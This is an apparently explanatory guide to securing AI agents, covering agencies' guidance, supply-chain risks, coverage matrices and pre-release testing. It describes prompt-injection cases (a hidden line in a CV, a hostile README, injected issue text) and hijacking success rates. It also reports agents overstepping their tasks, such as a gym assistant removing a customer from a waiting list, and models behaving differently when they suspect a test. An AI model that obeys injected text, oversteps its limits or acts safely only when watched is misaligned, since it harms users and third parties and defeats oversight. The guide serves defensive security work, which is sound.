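# Securing AI agents across their lifecycle: testing before release, control of downloaded components, and runtime limits

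## What AI agents load, what they can do, and where controls apply

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or a company's internal systems. A chatbot only returns text, but an agent can also edit files, send mail, run programs and make payments, often with nobody watching each step. It depends on a lot of material made by outsiders, including software packages, plugins, instruction files and usually the model itself. Securing an agent means controlling what goes into it and what it can do, from the first tests to retirement.

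In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), published joint guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only continues the text it is given, called its context. Some of the text it produces may be a request to use a tool. The harness is the software around the model that does everything else. It assembles the context, passes on tool requests, returns the results and can refuse a request. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. For example, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it, according to company documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026).

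The harness works in a loop. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey by Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), breaks the loop into planning a step, selecting a tool, executing the call and updating the record of the task's progress. It repeats until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. Each result goes back into the context, so a web page fetched in one cycle can shape a command issued in the next.

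In a separate note, ASD (2026) pointed to cyber security benchmarks on which a well-engineered harness mattered as much as the underlying model. A safety test result therefore applies to the specific model and harness tested, and may no longer hold if either changes.

Three further parts decide what the agent can reach.

- Tools are the actions on offer: browsing, running code, reading and writing files, querying databases, calling outside services for mail, payments or cloud computing. Harnesses usually connect them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) observes.
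- Memory is what the agent keeps between steps or between sessions. It can be as plain as a folder of text files. The agent both reads and writes it, so a bad entry made today can steer a task next month.
- Credentials are the keys and tokens that prove to a service that the agent may act there. Anyone who gains control of the agent gains the use of them.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* offers two measures, an agent's reachable surface and its effective blast radius. The reachable surface is everything open to the agent, which includes the systems and information it can get into, what it can do there, and which addresses it can connect to. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with controls in place. An agent with a wide surface may still have a small blast radius if something outside the model stops dangerous actions.

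Different organisations control different parts of an AI agent. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves continuing work on defences inside the model to model developers and points deployers to established measures such as isolation, narrow access rights and logs. Harness providers are a separate group. A company that buys its model and its harness can seldom change the model and may have little say over the harness, but it decides which systems and credentials to connect.

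### What an agent depends on

An artifact is any file or bundle the agent depends on. Most artifacts come from a registry, a service that publishes them for download, such as PyPI for Python packages, npm for JavaScript packages or a marketplace for skills. Many contain both code that the machine runs and text that the model reads.

| Artifact | What it is | Code it can bring | Text it can put before the model |
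|---|---|---|---|
| Package | A library of program code | Runs on installation or in use | Documentation |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | Some file formats can run code on loading | None, though the weights govern the response to all text |
| Plugin | An add-on that gives the harness new functions | Runs with whatever access the harness allows | Descriptions and prompts |
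| Skill | Written instructions for a kind of task | Scripts, in many cases | The instructions themselves |
| MCP server | A program that offers tools to the agent | The server program, if it runs locally | Tool descriptions and results |
| Configuration file | Settings for an agent or a project | Commands for the harness to run | Standing instructions |

Developers of conventional software mostly settle its dependencies before release. They list the libraries they want, a build tool turns each name into a specific file, and the team can check those files for signatures and known flaws. An agent, by contrast, may add dependencies in the middle of a task, picking a document, tool or package because it seems to fit the job. *SoK*, a survey of agentic supply chains by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), calls this "stochastic dependency resolution", in which the model's judgment of likelihood replaces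 a fixed reference to one file.

The paper's running example is a travel agent. A user asks it to book a flight to a conference in Berlin and a hotel nearby. It searches the web for hotels and finds a blog that advertises a corporate discount through an outside service. It then downloads and runs a Python library that the blog suggests. Nobody had vetted the blog, the service or the library, because nobody knew at release that the agent would come across them.

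Yang and colleagues draw the contrast between conventional software and agents somewhat too sharply, since a conventional build that names a package without fixing its version also takes whatever the registry serves that day. Operators also decide how freely an agent picks its own dependencies, and they can take away much of that choice. ASD and its partners recommend an approved list of tools and versions, which would have stopped the Berlin library. But no list can cover in advance the web pages, emails and documents an agent reads in its work, unless the operator gives up most of the agent's usefulness.

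### Prompt injection

The material an agent reads is a security problem because it can contain a prompt injection, which is text placed there so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, if a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs against a job description, a candidate with no access to that system may get an interview by hiding a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it.

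The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published it in December 2025. He disputes the comparison between the two attacks, which many security engineers find natural. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, input from a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping commands and data apart, so the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation. It receives instructions and documents as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training it to favour its operator's instructions, or marking which passages are data, makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

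David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He bases this on how models work rather than on a count of attacks, and he hedges it ("may never", "a good chance"). Other agencies seem to have been blunter, judging by iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. The practical advice for builders is much the same either way, which is to assume that some injected text will get through and to decide beforehand what the agent could then do.

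David C explains prompt injection with an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that acts on behalf of someone with few. At worst, an injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools, so he favours limits in ordinary software, outside the model. He quotes a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, an agent that reads mail from strangers could use only the tools that those strangers are allowed to use.

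Because of the same weakness, a text file with no executable code can do harm comparable to that of a malicious package. Dehghantanha sketches a scenario in which a coding assistant fetches a public project, sets it up, and then runs a hostile program because of a passage in the project's README, the plain-text introduction that comes with most code. The harness trusted the retrieved content, and nothing checked the shell command before it ran. Scanning the project's code for malware would have missed the passage.

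A signature can show who made a tool and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prevent misuse. Yang and colleagues point out that a misled agent can use a genuine tool to do something its owner never authorised, such as deleting the wrong file. Builders therefore need origin checks to keep out tampered code, and separate limits on what the agent does with sound code.

### The stages of an agent's life

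The controls fall into five stages, according to what is happening to the agent or the artifact at the time.

- Testing comes before release. The team runs the model and harness together, in a closed environment, and tries to make the agent misbehave.
- A pull fetches an artifact from a registry or repository. It happens when developers build the agent, and again whenever the agent installs something for itself.
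- Staging holds an approved artifact, or a new version of the agent, for tests before production. Promotion is the decision to let it through.
- Running covers the agent's real work, when the harness and the systems around it can restrict tools, credentials and network access.
- Withdrawal takes an artifact or an agent version out of use, cancels the credentials it could have exposed and puts a known good version back.

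The stages don't always run in order. When the model version changes, the whole agent goes back to testing. A package that the agent downloads during a task skips testing and staging and enters a running system directly, unless the operator forces the download through a checkpoint, such as an internal server that supplies only approved copies. A coverage matrix, a table of attack paths against stages, shows such gaps.

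At any stage, a control may prevent harm, detect it or help the team recover from it. Prevention stops the harmful event, as when the internal server refuses an unapproved library. Detection shows that something has gone wrong, perhaps through an alert when an agent contacts an address it has never used. Recovery limits the damage and restores service. It is the hardest to improvise because a payment or deletion may be impossible to reverse, and the team needs older versions and usable logs saved beforehand. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October on ten voluntary practices from US agencies for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with agents.

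Defence in depth means placing several controls along the same path, so that an attacker can't succeed just because one of them fails. In the Berlin case, the operator could refuse the unknown library at download. If the library got in anyway, a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) could keep it away from the company's files, and a limit on outgoing connections could stop it from sending data out. Dehghantanha considers this layering mandatory because no single safeguard is reliable against the worst inputs.

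Layers of control add protection only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example of a sandbox, which sets a boundary the agent cannot cross, and permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. If a permission is too broad, the boundary still holds, and if the sandbox leaks, the approval rule still applies to any action that has to go through the harness.

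### The joint guidance of May 2026

Six agencies wrote the guidance, according to NCSC-NZ (2026): ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They sort the risks of agents into five categories.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires. In the agencies' scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and the organisation reviewed that access only once, at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains the same access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions.

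Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system, such as using an unvetted component, separating agents weakly, or checking permissions only at start-up. Behaviour risks arise when agents act in ways nobody intended, with or without an attacker. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they cause restarts. Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world, through which one fault can spread. The agencies include tools and agents that load new packages while running in this category. Accountability risks arise when long, scattered logs make it hard to establish afterwards which component caused an action.

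The categories overlap a good deal. In three of the five accompanying scenarios, those for privilege, design and structure, a compromised or malicious component causes much of the damage. A team that assigned each category to a different department could therefore easily leave nobody responsible for components. The scenarios are invented, and the agencies report no incident counts and no trials of the controls they recommend. They also concede that methods for evaluating agent security are still immature. The guidance deserves weight as the shared judgement of six agencies that deal with intrusions professionally, but it is not evidence that a given control works.

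The agencies mainly advise organisations to deploy agents "incrementally, beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", widen access and autonomy as continuous evaluation supports it, and reduce both after failures. Organisations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should consider whether a simpler solution would work. Until standards mature, the agencies prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. This advice is in tension with the document's opening observation that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the British centre returned to the subject in August, urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

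It is also harder than it sounds to judge whether a task is low risk. Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant given the simple task of getting its user places in gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system, reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not reverse.

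## Mapping attack paths to controls

A task's risk depends on what the agent can reach while doing it, and the gym assistant could reach other customers' bookings. Before deployment, a team can assess this risk on paper by listing the agent's components and what it can access, writing down how each could lead to harm, and comparing those attack paths with its existing controls.

The example from here on is a coding agent at an invented software company whose customers report bugs in a public issue tracker. The agent reads an issue, edits a copy of the code in a sandbox, runs the tests and proposes a change, which a developer reviews before merging it into the product. It has a shell, installs packages when it needs them, and reads and answers issues through an MCP server. It loads one skill, which explains how the company runs its tests and includes a script. It keeps no memory between tasks.

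### The inventory

The first step is to list every artifact, tool, credential and reachable network address, with an owner and a version for each. For a file, the safest version to record is a digest, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes whenever the contents change.

| Item | Version on record | Owner | What it gives the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider's release name and date | Platform team | The choice of each step |
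| Harness and its settings file | Release number, digest of the settings | Platform team | Access to tools, approval rules |
| Shell | Digest of the sandbox image | Platform team | Any command the sandbox allows |
| Package installer | Release number, address it fetches from | Platform team | New packages in the middle of a task |
| Project packages | Exact version of each, including indirect ones | Application team | Code that runs with the agent's access |
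| Issue-tracker MCP server | Release number and digest | Support team | Text from the public, the ability to reply |
| Testing skill | Digest of the text and the script | Application team | Instructions and a script |
| Repository token | Issue date, expiry date, permissions | Application team | The right to push branches and propose changes |
| Issue-tracker token | Issue date, expiry date, permissions | Support team | The right to read and comment |
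| Network addresses | Date of the current approved list | Security team | Package server, code host, issue tracker, model provider |

The owner is whoever has authority to approve changes to the item and can switch it off. A token has no version number, so the team records its dates and permissions. The team will need these records after an incident to determine which tokens were active that day and what they allowed.

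*Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026) recommends a central registry that gives each tool a risk rating and lists the agents allowed to call it. It compares agents that teams run outside the managed platform to shadow IT, the software that staff install without approval. These agents bypass every control on the platform, and an inventory built from official records will miss them.

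### What a bill of materials adds

Suppliers can provide part of the inventory as a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets the current baseline for its contents. It replaced a 2021 US list and also covers AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026).

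In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines that add fields for AI systems. The fields fall into seven clusters: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance measures. A model's entry gives its producer, version, any earlier model it derives from and a digest of the weights. The system's entry describes how data moves between components and which outside services they call. Where a producer supplies no version, the field should read "unknown". This is a good rule for any inventory, because a blank can also mean that nobody looked.

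The example company can't fill in every field. It reaches its model through the provider's service and never holds the weights, so it can't compute a digest of them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that providers issue a certificate tying a model's name to one version of their service, much as a website's certificate ties its name to a key. The survey would also add prompts, initial memory and MCP servers to the list, since these shape what an agent does and a version number can't fully describe a model's behaviour. The design is conceptual, and the customer would still have to trust the provider's word.

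A list of components also leaves out what the agent is allowed to do. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) points out that such a list may show that an agent imports a browser library but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. Dutta and Moharir designed a bill of materials with fields for tool permissions, credential scope, approval rules and logs, and filled it in for 13 open-source agents. To compare it with older kinds, they defined 14 categories of risk and the fields a reviewer would need to notice each one. Lists like an ordinary SBOM exposed 10.5% of the applicable categories, lists like an AI bill of materials exposed 20.9%, and their own exposed 100%.

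The 100% follows almost automatically, because Dutta and Moharir chose both the risks and the fields. The low figures also depend on that choice, though the gap is real. They also changed the declared permissions 33 times, and their software identified every change. This helps spot a permission that has grown unnoticed between releases, provided somebody declares it. Dutta and Moharir don't assume that a bill of materials prevents attacks by itself.

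The list also does not prove what is running. Radanliev et al. (2026) object that suppliers typically produce these lists with no verifiable link to the live system. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) proposes that software agents keep the list current at runtime, which could narrow the gap, but the company would then have to secure those agents too. For now, the company has to fill in the last column of the inventory itself by checking actual permissions on live systems.

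### Four attack paths

The second step is to list the attack paths. Each path starts with an event, passes through items in the inventory, and ends in harm. The coding agent has four such paths.

- **A malicious package version.** An attacker publishes a harmful new version of a library that the project uses. The agent installs it, and the code runs with access to the repository token.
- **A skill changed after approval.** Someone alters the testing skill after the company has reviewed it. The agent loads the new text and follows it.
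- **Hostile text in an issue.** A stranger posts an issue containing a prompt injection. The MCP server passes on the text, and the agent uses its own tools on the stranger's behalf.
- **An out-of-scope action.** Nobody attacks. Told to make the tests pass, the agent resets a test database that other teams also use.

The developer's review can catch a bad change to the code, but it happens after the shell commands have run.

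The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* helps to find paths that a team has missed. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community that publishes security guidance. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced the list in December 2025, with these entries:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
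4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

Hostile issue text is a goal hijack. SC Media reports that OWASP drew on 2025 attacks in which public issue text helped hijack developers' agents. The package and the skill belong under supply chain, although the package also fits unexpected code execution. Entries 7 and 8 mostly concern several agents working together, so the company can set them aside for now while it runs a single agent. The company had overlooked a path that fits entry 9, in which the agent explains a bad change so convincingly that the reviewer merges it.

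The out-of-scope action is harder to classify. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by a member of the list's review board, quotes a definition of tool misuse that fits it well, in which the agent stays within its privileges but uses a legitimate tool unsafely. The quoted definition of rogue agents covers malicious or compromised ones, but the announcement also applies that entry to misaligned and self-directed behaviour. The controls are the same under either heading, so a team should just choose one.

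Copying the names of the list's entries is safer than copying their numbers. Aurelius and Vitruvius give cascading hallucination as number 4 and cite an eleventh entry, but the list has only ten.

### The coverage matrix

Step three maps the attack paths to the five stages. P marks prevention, D marks detection and R marks recovery. In the first column, detection means finding a weakness before an attacker does.

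| Attack path | Testing | Pull | Staging | Running | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package version | None | Package proxy holds back new versions (P) | Trial installation (D) | Egress control (P) | Proxy blocks the version, team replaces tokens (R) |
| Skill changed after approval | None | Harness checks the digest (P) | Developer reviews each new version (P) | Egress control (P) | Team restores the approved copy (R) |
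| Hostile text in an issue | Trial issues with planted instructions (D) | None | Same trials on each new agent version (D) | Harness removes write access after a public issue (P), egress control (P) | Team replaces tokens and reverses changes (R) |
| Out-of-scope action | Practice tasks on copied systems (D) | None | Same tasks on each new agent version (D) | Harness asks a person before deletions (P), narrow tokens (P) | Team restores a backup (R) |

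The package proxy is the internal server that supplies approved copies of packages. Here it also enforces a waiting period, which blocks installation of a version until it has been public for a set time. Egress control limits the sandbox's outgoing connections.

An empty cell isn't always a gap. The team could not have found the harmful package version or the altered skill when testing the agent, because neither existed yet. The issue arrives as the result of a tool call, so checks on downloads won't catch it.

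The running column contains no detection, so if a control there fails, nobody finds out and the recovery measures in the next column never start. The company should add an alert, perhaps for blocked connections or for commands unrelated to the issue. A list of products would hide this gap, because each product on it does something useful.

The running column can also be split into finer stages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. It places filters on what the agent perceives, checks on its plans, permission gates and sandboxes around its actions, and diagnostics where it reflects, with logs throughout. A filter could act on the hostile issue when the text arrives, and a permission gate could act when the agent tries to use a tool.

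Each control then needs a named fault that would disable it.

| Control | Where it operates | Fault that would disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Package proxy | The shell can reach the public registry directly |
| Trial installation | Staging sandbox | The package behaves well during the trial |
| Egress control | Network firewall | An approved address accepts stolen data |
| Digest check | Harness | Whoever changes the skill can also change the recorded digest |
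| Review of new skill versions | Development team | The reviewer reads the instructions and skips the script |
| Removal of write access | Harness | The harness treats a public issue as internal |
| Approval before deletions | Harness | The harness fails to recognise a command as a deletion |
| Narrow tokens | Code host and issue tracker | Someone widened a token for an earlier job |
| Trial issues and practice tasks | Test environment | The trials cover only problems the team already knows |
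| Blocking a bad version | Package proxy | Running sandboxes keep copies they have already installed |
| Replacing tokens | Platform team | The inventory omits a token |
| Restoring the skill or reversing changes | Code host | The team can't tell which version was the last good one |
| Restoring a backup | Storage system | The agent can delete the backups |

Naming the fault is the most useful part of the exercise because each named fault can be tested. For example, someone can try to reach the public registry from the agent's shell.

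### Two ways a full matrix misleads

A waiting period set in the proxy has no effect on traffic that bypasses the proxy. Until someone tests whether traffic can bypass it, the table may list the waiting period as a control even though it protects nothing.

In *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, Velida checked his own health-data agent against the nine controls that OWASP lists for supply chain risks. He counted five as fully in place and four as partial. One of the nine is a kill switch, which immediately disables a compromised tool or connection. Velida writes that teams should build and test kill switches in advance, and he describes three of his own, but he does not report running a drill with them.

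One of the three measures for shutting out the agent switches the gateway from checking signed tokens to checking subscription keys. This might not work, because the agent's code attaches a subscription key to every call it makes to the services behind that gateway. A drill would show whether the agent is blocked. The other two measures, revoking the key and disabling the agent's identity, look sounder, but revoking the key takes effect "within minutes", during which the agent could still make many calls.

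A filled cell should therefore show the date of the last test, the agent version and the result. Testers must try to get past the control, as Aurelius and Vitruvius recommend for guardrails. They also warn that agent frameworks change often, and that a control built for one version may stop working after an upgrade. After each upgrade, the affected cells should be reset to "untested".

The matrix can also mislead when one component fills several cells. In the example, the harness checks the skill's digest, removes write access after a public issue and asks a person before deletions. These look like separate defences on three paths, but if all three depend on the same settings file and the agent's shell can write to it, one edit can switch them all off.

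The company can find such dependencies by crossing out every cell that relies on a given component and seeing which controls remain. Without the harness, only egress control remains against the changed skill and the hostile issue text. The developer's review of the skill is also lost, because the digest check was what sent changed text to the reviewer. Only the narrow tokens remain against the out-of-scope action, and they may not govern the test database at all. The company could move the settings file out of the agent's reach, and it could configure the database to reject resets. The second measure is better because it still works if the harness has another flaw.

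Egress control deserves the same treatment, as it appears in three rows and depends on one firewall.

### What OWASP and the Singapore Consensus leave to the user

A team can check its matrix against published frameworks, and two of the broadest are the OWASP list and the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The second came out of a meeting on AI safety research that Singapore organised in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles in three stages:

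- design and development: least privilege, traceable identity and auditability
- testing and deployment: validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability
- operation and monitoring: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight

Neither document is binding. OWASP (2025) calls its list a "clear starting point". The Singapore contributors, who describe their findings as exploratory, looked for practices that several organisations had independently adopted or recommended. Such agreement is a reason to consider a control, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the control stops.

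OWASP sorts by risk, so the user has to decide at which stage each measure belongs. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) found scenarios about package management in all ten OWASP entries. The Singapore principles instead follow the agent's lifecycle and assign separate duties to its developers, the organisations that deploy it and cloud platforms.

The Singapore Consensus recommends more testing than OWASP does, judging by Resilient Cyber's summary of OWASP's recommendations. It says developers should attack their own agents and keep doing so as the agents change. Deployers should test their own tool connections and dependencies, including by simulating a compromised tool, and outside evaluators should check the results in realistic conditions. OWASP's recommendations focus more on how agents are built and run, though they include pre-production checks for code that agents generate.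 The Singapore Consensus leaves deployers to set the release criteria and decide how much autonomy to grant, so the example company still has to decide how many planted instructions can succeed in testing before it blocks a release.

OWASP is much more specific about pulls and staging. Its supply chain controls, which Velida quotes, include approved lists, exact versions, automatic rejection of unsigned packages, and gradual rollout with rollback if behaviour changes. They also apply to prompts and tool definitions, so they cover the testing skill. The quoted controls don't specify how long to hold back a new version or who may grant an exception. The Singapore Consensus places dependencies under adversarial resilience rather than giving downloads a separate stage, and it lists the supply chain for tools among its open problems.

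The two agree most closely on controls for running agents. Both call for narrow permissions, isolation, monitoring and a person's approval for serious actions. The Singapore contributors add that monitoring must run independently of the agent, and that the agent must not be able to tamper with the means of stopping it. A settings file that the agent can edit through its shell would not meet that requirement. Deployers decide which actions need approval. For guidance, the companion report cites Singapore's framework for agents, which lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by users. Resetting a shared database is irreversible without a backup, so it belongs on the company's list. The list should stay short, because the contributors report that people who see too many approval requests start approving them without looking.

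OWASP calls for a kill switch that can withdraw agents across all deployments at once. The Singapore principle of interruptibility covers pausing, stopping and reversing an agent's actions, but its contributors leave permanent retirement to future work. Aurelius and Vitruvius describe retiring an agent by revoking its credentials, removing its access to tools and archiving its audit trail. The inventory lists those credentials and tools if somebody has kept it up to date.

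## Testing the agent before release

Testing starts with freezing the exact version of the agent. The example company's release record lists the version or digest of the model, the harness and its settings, the sandbox image, the MCP server and the skill, along with the permissions on each token, all copied from its inventory. The company adds two items that an inventory often lacks: the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, and the model's own settings, such as how long it may reason before it acts. Nobody should change any of these until the tests are over.

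### Forbidden outcomes

The team then lists the outcomes that must never happen, in terms that a program can check. "The agent handles issues safely" is no use to a tester. For the coding agent, the list could be:

- Private code or a token reaches an address outside the approved list.
- A public reply contains text from a private file.
- The agent deletes or resets data outside its own sandbox without a person's approval.
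- A proposed change touches files that have nothing to do with the issue, such as the settings that control who can release the product.

Each test should record separately whether the agent attempted the forbidden action and whether the action took effect. If the agent tries to send a token to a stranger and the firewall blocks it, the model has failed but the firewall has worked. The team needs the record of attempts to see how heavily it relies on the firewall, and the record of outcomes to see whether the agent is well contained.

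Testers should look for these outcomes in the firewall, database and code host records, because a hijacked agent may mislead them about what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which an attack usually counted only if the agent's final reply also concealed it. Participants still recorded 8,648 successful attacks.

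### Component tests and what they miss

Component tests come first because they take little effort and give clear results. They check that the firewall blocks an address that isn't on the list, the package proxy refuses a version that is too new, the harness rejects a skill whose digest has changed, and the repository token fails on another team's repository. Most of these checks come from the list of faults that would disable each control.

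Passing every component test shows little about the agent as a whole. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating agents and identifies five assumptions of conventional testing that hold less well for agents. The examples here apply these assumptions to the coding agent.

| Assumption in conventional testing | How the coding agent breaks it |
|---|---|
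| The same test gives the same result | The agent may fix an issue cleanly nine times and reset the database on the tenth |
| Sound parts make a sound whole | A sequence of calls can do harm although each call is correct |
| Exact rules can express the requirements | "Change only what the issue needs" depends on the issue |
| A test environment can stand in for the real one | Strangers keep posting issues that nobody foresaw |
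| A result stays valid after release | The model, the tools and the issues all change |

The second assumption explains most of what component tests miss. Suppose an agent's issue tracker returns a public issue, its file tool opens a private configuration file, and its comment tool posts a reply. Each tool works correctly and passes its own test, but together they can publish a password even though none of them has a defect. The fault is in the agent's decision to make those three calls in that order, which occurs only when the whole agent runs.

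Mirto and colleagues still consider component tests essential for tool wrappers, interfaces and other parts with stable behaviour. They also concede that engineers have long dealt with some of these problems, such as unpredictable timing in distributed software. Their review counts and sorts papers without grading their quality, and they say that evidence about complete runs of deployed agents is still scarce. The five assumptions are therefore a well-argued synthesis, and the case for testing the whole agent rests more on reasoning like the password example than on a measured rate of missed failures.

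### A payment system tested in three ways

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets a shopping agent pay on a user's behalf with signed authorisations. They catalogued 48 threats and built a three-layer scanner. The static layer checks source code and configuration against fixed rules. The specification layer uses a language model to compare how the shopper's, merchant's and payment firms' software each describe the same transaction. The live-probe layer runs scripted attacks against a test copy of the agent.

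No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the researchers built their own test system. They ran each layer alone and in combination, five times each, on four deployment designs containing 18 threat cases in all.

| Which layers found the threat when run alone | Cases |
|---|---|
| Static layer only | 3 |
| Specification layer only | 3 |
| Live probes only | 1 |
| More than one layer, at least some of the time | 7 |
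| None | 4 |

The static layer alone found 10 cases, and adding the other two layers raised the total to 14. Only the live probes found a tool call that the agent could make out of order or before the user had consented.

All four misses are cases of what Aviv and colleagues call semantic manipulation, in which the agent authorises something the user didn't intend although every signature is valid. The three layers together detected all nine of the other cases but only five of the nine semantic manipulation cases. In one of the misses, a chain of agents took steps that were each valid but added up to a payment beyond what the user wanted, the same kind of failure as the published password.

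The study is small, and the same team wrote the threat catalogue, the scanner and the test system. It doesn't show how often the scanner would raise false alarms on other people's software. It may also undervalue live testing, because the probes were fixed scripts and the team hadn't written one for every threat. The two layers that use a language model were also inconsistent. The live probes caught one of the threats in only two of five runs, so a single clean scan would have been misleading. The result supports using several kinds of test, but the proportions may not carry over to other systems.

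### Testing the assembled agent

The whole agent needs a test environment with the same tools and permissions as production but no connection to real systems or data. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* recommends copying the production architecture and data flows while giving the test agent its own memory, credentials and tool endpoints. Testers agree beforehand which systems are in scope. If several agents work together, testers check each link between two agents before testing the full chain. A badly isolated test can itself cause an incident, so the environment needs controls too.

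For the coding agent, the company could set up a copy of the repository, a private issue tracker, a database of invented records and a dummy token that logs every use. The token should have the same permissions as the real one. If it has fewer, the test will miss actions the agent could take in production.

The testers then run the agent on two sets of bug reports. The first contains ordinary reports, including some that could lead the agent to overstep, such as one about a test that fails only because the shared database holds stale data. The second contains the same reports with planted instructions. They run each report several times because the agent may act differently each time.

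A realistic test also reduces the chance that the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than it would in real use. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the caution, since the most obvious hazards may also look most like tests. In one episode, a model noted that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where refusal might be the right answer, but carried out the unsafe instruction.

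The absence of such remarks proves little. None appeared in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2 on the same benchmark, and the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely to show whether they made any. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

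A promising remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments of GPT-5.2 with conventional tests on three measures of test awareness. All three rates in the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates, much closer than in the conventional alignment tests. The example company could similarly replay old issues with the customers' details removed.

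Unrealistic tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to near zero once testers made the environment more realistic and did less to nudge the model towards misbehaviour. A team therefore can't correct for an unrealistic test by adding a safety margin, because it doesn't know whether the test overstates or understates the risk.

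### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Many teams test against a fixed list of planted instructions from earlier research. This is useful for checking that an old weakness hasn't returned, but a real attacker can study the defence and try something else. Several studies have measured how much difference this makes.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports tests of an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The staff used AgentDojo, an open test framework with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. The staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model, which raised the success rate to 81%. They developed the attacks on one random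 set of office tasks and scored them on another, so the rise can't come from fitting the attacks to the scored tasks. The attacks also worked on the travel, messaging and banking tasks.

In the second experiment, the staff tested the effect of repeated attempts by trying each attack 25 times on five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25. The average covered very different harms, from sending an innocuous email to running a malicious program, and the program task had both a high success rate and severe consequences. A release report should therefore give a separate figure for each forbidden outcome.

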